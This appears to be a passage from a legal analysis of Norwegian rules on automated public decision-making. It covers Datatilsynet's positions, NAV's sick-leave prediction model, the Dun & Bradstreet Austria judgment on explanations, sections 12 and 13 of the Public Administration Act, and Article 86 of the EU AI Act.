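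### Where Datatilsynet stands

Datatilsynet's oldest and clearest general statement on the precision of the law is that the more intrusive a measure is, the more explicit the law must be. The statement concerned Husbanken, the state housing bank, which relied on general provisions in the Public Administration Act and the Personal Data Act of the time to check people who received housing support. Datatilsynet disagreed that these provisions were enough, citing the principle that the state needs legal authority to interfere with people's freedom, and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Husbanken's case was then pending before the Privacy Appeals Board, but the ministry wanted to put the processing, including the checks, into new provisions in the Housing Support Act whatever the outcome. Datatilsynet welcomed this plan.

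The letter predates the GDPR and concerned checks on recipients, so it does not settle what Article 22 requires. Its principle still fits automated decisions well. It suggests that the legal basis must be more precise when the decision is more serious, so a general provision could support a minor decision but not the refusal of an important benefit.

Ten years later Datatilsynet commented on a proposal to let the police automate decisions on firearms. The ministry wanted to make the work more efficient and shorten applicants' waiting time. In its *Høringssvar* (2024), dated 1 March, Datatilsynet did not oppose the proposal. It credited the ministry with thoroughly discussing how to word the provision, including the right to have a human handle the case, and made two recommendations.

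Datatilsynet wanted further discussion of the right to an explanation. It understood that the system would use police registers and that some of the information might have to remain secret from the applicant. This made it unclear how the right would fit with the duty to give reasons under the Public Administration Act and the confidentiality rules in the Police Databases Act. Section 16 of the Personal Data Act, which contains exceptions to people's rights, was also relevant. Datatilsynet did not propose a solution, but it linked openness to legal protection and trust in new technology.

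It also recommended a clearer power to make regulations, and offered section 4 a of the NAV Act as a model. That section lists the subjects a ministry may regulate:

- the purpose of the processing and who is responsible for it
- which types of personal data the agency may process, and about whom
- the use of automated decisions
- the keeping of registers and access to them

Finally, Datatilsynet reminded the ministry that before the system went into use, it had to carry out a data protection impact assessment and follow the rules on prior consultation (Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR). A valid legal basis does not replace these steps, because the assessment covers the actual system, which may not exist when the Storting votes on the law.

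In these comments, Datatilsynet comes closest to favouring a specific legal authority for automated decisions in each field, with the details in regulations. It wanted the Firearms Act to make clear what the ministry could decide later, but did not ask the Storting to write every safeguard into the act.

Datatilsynet's demand is fairly modest, because the list in section 4 a is not exhaustive and the ministry may issue regulations but does not have to. The immigration bill from 2017–2018 had already used a very similar list, so Datatilsynet was recommending an established way of drafting rather than a stricter one. The letter is weak evidence against a general act, because the ministry had proposed a special authority and Datatilsynet had no reason to discuss alternatives.

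### Training a model on past cases

The sandbox report on NAV adds that an authority needs a legal basis for training the model. Datatilsynet doubted that NAV had one.

When an adviser uses a model, NAV processes data about someone whose case it must decide. To train the model, NAV needs records of many people who were on sick leave earlier, and the training does not help their own cases. A provision that lets an agency process the data it needs to decide a case does not clearly cover training. Permission to automate a decision does not clearly cover it either, because that permission concerns what the finished system may do.

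A ministry that wants an agency to use machine learning should therefore address development separately. The problem is smaller for a system that only applies fixed rules, because its developers translate the law into code and do not need old cases to find patterns. They may still want real data for testing.

### Housing support and financial supervision

Husbanken makes over 1.5 million individual decisions a year, so housing support is a strong candidate for automation. The Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development (Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet) covered both personal data and automated decisions in its proposal, *Forslag til endringer i bostøtteloven*. According to NIM (2025), the proposal contains three new legal bases for Husbanken's processing. Datatilsynet also responded, according to its list for 2025, but searches did not find the text, and NIM's comments do not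 establish Datatilsynet's position.

The bill that the Storting considered in the 2025–2026 session lets the authorities process personal data to develop, operate and maintain the digital systems, as well as to handle applications. This partly closes the gap that Datatilsynet found in NAV's case. It is less certain that "develop" includes training a model on former recipients' data, which is more intrusive than testing a program that calculates a benefit.

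On 30 June 2026 the ministry sent out a further proposal on Husbanken's use of personal data. It again includes a legal basis for developing IT systems, and it leaves details to regulations to make the rules more flexible. An act would provide the authority for the field, as Datatilsynet wanted in 2014, but the ministry could change much of the content without returning to the Storting.

Another proposal from June 2026 concerns Finanstilsynet, the Financial Supervisory Authority. Ministries have continued to draft rules for individual agencies since the Storting passed the general act. Much of Finanstilsynet's work concerns banks and other companies, but it also licenses individuals, such as auditors and estate agents. A fully automated refusal could stop one of them from practising. Finanstilsynet would need special authority to automate that decision, even if section 11 alone allowed it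 to automate a similar decision about a company.

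## What people must be told about an automated decision

An agency that may automate a decision must also inform the people affected. It has three separate duties:

- General information: people must be able to find out that the agency uses their data, which kinds of data it uses and why.
- Information about the logic: the agency must describe how the system works and what the processing may mean for them.
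- Explanation of one result: the agency must tell a particular person why the system reached its result in their case.

An applicant could receive the first two in full and still not know why a system refused them child benefit.

### Datatilsynet's view of the three duties

Datatilsynet first set out its view in *Artificial intelligence and privacy* (January 2018), before the GDPR took effect. It did not think a controller always had to open the "black box", but the person had to be able to understand why a decision turned out as it did, or what would have to change for it to turn out differently. In *GDPR og kunstig intelligens i finanssektoren*, a set of slides for the finance sector, the lawyer Jarbekk quotes Datatilsynet's reason, which is that the information must be understandable, so an extensive explanation of the algorithm is not always necessary.

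In *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV*, Datatilsynet expects general information to appear mainly in a privacy notice that is easy to find and clearly written. NAV's general notice lists "making automated decisions" alongside activities such as registering and storing data, but doesn't explain how NAV automates decisions. NAV describes the process on a separate page and names the benefits concerned, including child benefit, unemployment benefit and retirement pension.

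Controllers must give people meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision, at least when the decision falls under Article 22. Datatilsynet concedes that it is not obvious what this duty requires. It advises controllers to avoid explanations based on advanced mathematics and to illustrate the likely consequences, for instance by showing earlier outcomes visually.

Datatilsynet was more hesitant about whether people have a right to an explanation of their own result. It found no such right in the articles of the GDPR. Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision, but a recital is not binding and cannot create a right alone. A few lines later, however, Datatilsynet wrote that the explanation of an Article 22 decision must enable the person to understand why it turned out as it did, although the controller need not release the source code. A controller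 could hardly do this without explaining the individual result, so Datatilsynet was in effect asking for an explanation it had not recognised as a right.

It also describes a choice between a more accurate technical explanation and a less accurate one that people can follow. NAV could not usefully show an adviser how each of 100 variables had contributed to a prediction, so it would have to group them and select some to show.

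Profiling outside Article 22 may also require an explanation. Datatilsynet points to the unequal power between NAV and the people it deals with, and says the principles of fairness and openness may sometimes require more than the specific rules. It leaves the controller to work out whether an explanation is an obligation or only good practice.

### What the draft screen would tell the person on sick leave

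NAV drafted a screen that would show its advisers three factors pointing to a longer absence and three pointing to a shorter one. It was only considering whether to give the person on sick leave the main factors as well. It wanted to tell people beforehand how it had built the model, which variables the model used and that they could object to the prediction.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the screen shows a back diagnosis and two long absences last year as signs of a longer absence. The person could check both, and would know what to ask NAV to correct if the doctor had since changed the diagnosis or one of the absences belonged to somebody else.

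They would not learn how much each factor counted. Three factors on each side look balanced even if those on one side are far stronger. They would also learn nothing about the variables that NAV left out, which could matter a lot. Sivilombudet mentions a NAV system that used the doctor's age to predict how long people would be on sick leave. Anyone who saw that among the six factors would probably object at once, but they would not see it if it came seventh or if NAV had placed it in a group called "information about the sick note".

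The screen also covers only the prediction. An adviser has to judge whether a meeting is obviously unnecessary, and someone who must attend one needs to know the reasons for that judgement, which only the adviser can give. If NAV automated the whole process, the person would instead need to know what predicted length triggers a meeting and how close their own case was to that limit.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

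On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on individual explanations in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the assessment was made. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given enough information, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling took no action, and the dispute continued.

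The EU court held that a person has a right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to their own data. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

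Datatilsynet was therefore correct about the recital but too cautious about the right itself. The right follows from a binding article, so the preamble's status no longer matters much. The rest of Datatilsynet's position holds up well. The court did not require the company to hand over its algorithm, and the court's suggestion about different data closely resembles what Datatilsynet wrote in 2018.

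NAV's six factors would probably not be enough if the model decided alone. People cannot tell from a list of factors without weights whether a correction would have changed the outcome. NAV could add a sentence such as "without last year's absences, the system would not have called you to a meeting", which would be more useful than ten more variables.

Under the judgment, a person gets an explanation only if they ask for it, and the court's reasoning concerns only decisions covered by Article 22. After SCHUFA, those decisions can include a score that someone else relies on heavily, so involving an adviser does not necessarily remove the right to an explanation.

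The court also ruled that a company cannot withhold information simply by invoking trade secrets. It must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. National law cannot impose a general rule against access to trade secrets. In Norway, Datatilsynet could therefore have to decide how much of a system a person may see.

### Explanation under section 12

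Section 12 of the Public Administration Act of 2025, as Stortinget passed it, requires an agency to explain an Article 22 decision even if the person does not ask. The agency must give the explanation as soon as possible after the decision and, for an individual decision, no later than in the notice. It must also tell the person about the right to manual review. Separately, for the system itself, it must prevent and correct errors in the data, avoid unjustified discrimination and use suitable mathematical and statistical methods.

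The act does not specify what an explanation must contain. According to Sivilombudet, the ministry writes in the bill that the explanation should cover the facts behind the decision, any weighting of them and what decided the outcome. Sivilombudet wants the planned regulation to require at least these, since people can hardly contest a decision without them. Advokatforeningen wants the explanation to give people enough information to decide whether to contest the result. Both suggest that an agency could combine the explanation with the ordinary reasons for an individual decision, which would save work and avoid sending the recipient two overlapping texts.

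Juristforbundet's *Forskrift om automatisert saksbehandling i forvaltningen* (2025) gives a more practical test, which is that a person should be able to take the decision and the explanation to a lawyer without paying extra because the explanation is hard to understand. The association, which has members in NAV, also wants the decision to identify any information the system collected beyond what the applicant supplied, because the applicant doesn't know what a register contained.

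Norway's human rights institution (NIM) made no specific requests. It told the ministry that it lacked the capacity to go through the questions in time, and referred the ministry to a chapter on procedural guarantees in its own *Ny teknologi og menneskerettigheter* (2022) and to a Danish report on algorithms in case handling. Searches found no comment by Datatilsynet on sections 12 or 13.

An agency may omit from the explanation anything it could withhold from a party under section 50 of the act. Datatilsynet had already raised this kind of conflict between secrecy and explanation in its letter on firearms licences. Dun & Bradstreet Austria does not resolve it, because the case concerned trade secrets, and the GDPR allows national law to restrict people's rights for purposes such as public security. But if the decision was based on the secret information, the rest of the explanation is of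 little use to someone who wants to contest the decision. Manual review is then more important, because an official may be able to check information that the applicant cannot see.

For efficiency, the act also lets the government provide by regulation that people receive an explanation of certain types of decision only on request. This seems reasonable where a system grants thousands of parents the full child benefit they applied for. Removing the right to explanation or review altogether is allowed only if weighty reasons make it necessary, and Juristforbundet wants to rule out such removal for benefits that people live on.

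### Manual review and the right to appeal

The act does not say what manual review must involve. According to Sivilombudet, the ministry thinks the review must be able to lead to a new decision with different content, and the reviewer must consider any views the person puts forward. Sivilombudet wants the regulation to set out the reviewer's duties and the possible outcomes, as the act already does for appeals. Juristforbundet asks for an assessment by a competent person who has the power to change the decision.

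Someone who asks for a review could miss the appeal deadline while waiting for the result. The Ombud thinks the deadline should be paused during that time, and the ministry has accepted that such rules may be necessary. Juristforbundet would start a new deadline when the person receives the result, whether or not the decision has changed. This would protect people who ask for a review when they mean to appeal.

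Agencies worry about handling the same case twice, and Juristforbundet supports a request from KS, the association of local authorities, for clarification to avoid wasting resources. But review and appeal are not always independent checks. In NAV, the directorate that develops and runs the automated systems now also includes the appeals body. Juristforbundet asks whether a recipient really gets a second assessment when the organisation that programmed a rule also hears complaints about it.

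### Decisions that a machine only helps to make

The Ombud told the Storting's justice committee in April 2025 that the right to explanation in section 12 did not cover decision support. The committee replied in Stortinget's *Innst. 478 L (2024–2025)* (2025) that, in its view, the right also applies when the automated part is only one element of an individual decision and provides central support for it.

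Sivilombudet accepts this but points out that agencies also use decision support, such as the sick-leave model, for decisions that are neither individual decisions nor covered by Article 22. A call to a dialogue meeting is not an individual decision, so if the adviser makes a real assessment, the person on sick leave gets no explanation under section 12. They would have to rely on the general principles that Datatilsynet invoked in 2022.

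The Ombud wants a right to explanation for every decision and for decision support, although it doubts the government could introduce this by regulation. It wants the right mainly because officials may adopt a system's suggestion without investigating further. It also argues that individual explanations would have exposed faulty systems earlier, and mentions COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending that consistently rated Black prisoners as higher risk.

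This argument works better for some faults than for others. An explanation could reveal that a model uses the doctor's age. But COMPAS did not take race as an input, so a list of the decisive factors in one prisoner's case might have looked harmless. Someone had to compare racial groups to find the pattern. In the NAV report, Datatilsynet similarly proposed that advisers should see outcomes for comparable groups as well as the explanation of a single prediction.

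### Publishing the legal content of a system

Section 13 requires the agency to document the legal content of an automated case-handling system and to publish the documentation unless special considerations weigh against it. According to Sivilombudet, the ministry is mainly referring to how the agency translated legal sources into the system, including how it resolved doubts about interpretation and dealt with discretion.

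NAV's automated cuts in disability benefit suggest that published documentation is needed. Documentation that named the income register as the data source could have helped an outside lawyer spot the gap in the register's data. A recipient who read only their own decision would have been much less likely to find a fault that affected many people. The documentation must be specific enough to help, because a statement that the system "deducts income in accordance with the Act" would not have revealed the gap.

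The Ombud therefore suggests considering whether the regulation should require agencies to list the information they use and where they get it. It also wants the documentation to be ready when the system goes into use and kept up to date. Advokatforeningen would require agencies to state which legal sources they have applied, how they have interpreted them and how they have taken later changes into account.

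Agencies have good reasons to keep some information secret. If an agency published exactly what triggers a check for benefit fraud, people could adapt to avoid being checked. Security and trade secrets may also justify withholding information. The Ombud accepts these reasons but insists that people must still be able to understand how the agency has resolved the legal questions. Similarly, Juristforbundet says an agency might exceptionally withhold the code and exact thresholds but must always explain how the system works. Advokatforeningen wants a narrow exception, and points out that even if the agency does not publish, a party or a journalist may still have a right of access under other rules.

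The press organisations Norsk Journalistlag, Norsk Redaktørforening and Norsk Presseforbund argue that automation should increase openness and must not weaken the duty to keep records. Juristforbundet agrees and cites a recent case in which the county governor for Troms and Finnmark found that chat logs count as documents when an official uses AI to prepare a case. Unlike documentation of an AI system's legal content, such logs can show what an official asked the system.

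Section 13 is hardest to comply with when a system uses machine learning. An agency can describe each rule in a fixed-rule system before the first application arrives. But the developers of a machine learning system may not know in advance which patterns will determine the outcome of a new case, and those patterns may change when the agency retrains the system. Sivilombudet is unsure whether an agency could comply with section 13 at all for such a system, and sees individual explanations as a partial remedy.

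### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

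Article 86 of the AI Act would apply even when a human made the decision, so it would close part of the gap that the Ombud described. It covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It is doubtful that a model that helps decide whether to hold a dialogue meeting counts as high-risk. Programs that only apply rules written by people generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI, so Article 86 probably excludes many automated benefit decisions.

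Nobody can rely on Article 86 as Norwegian law until the AI Act becomes part of the EEA Agreement and the Storting gives it effect. In autumn 2025, a draft Norwegian AI act was still out for consultation. Datatilsynet commented on 29 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Norwegian Data Protection Authority submitted consultation statement on proposed Act* (2025), but we could not find its view of Article 86. Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet (2025), the Labour and Welfare Directorate, largely supported the draft the next day. We could not establish how far the act has progressed since.
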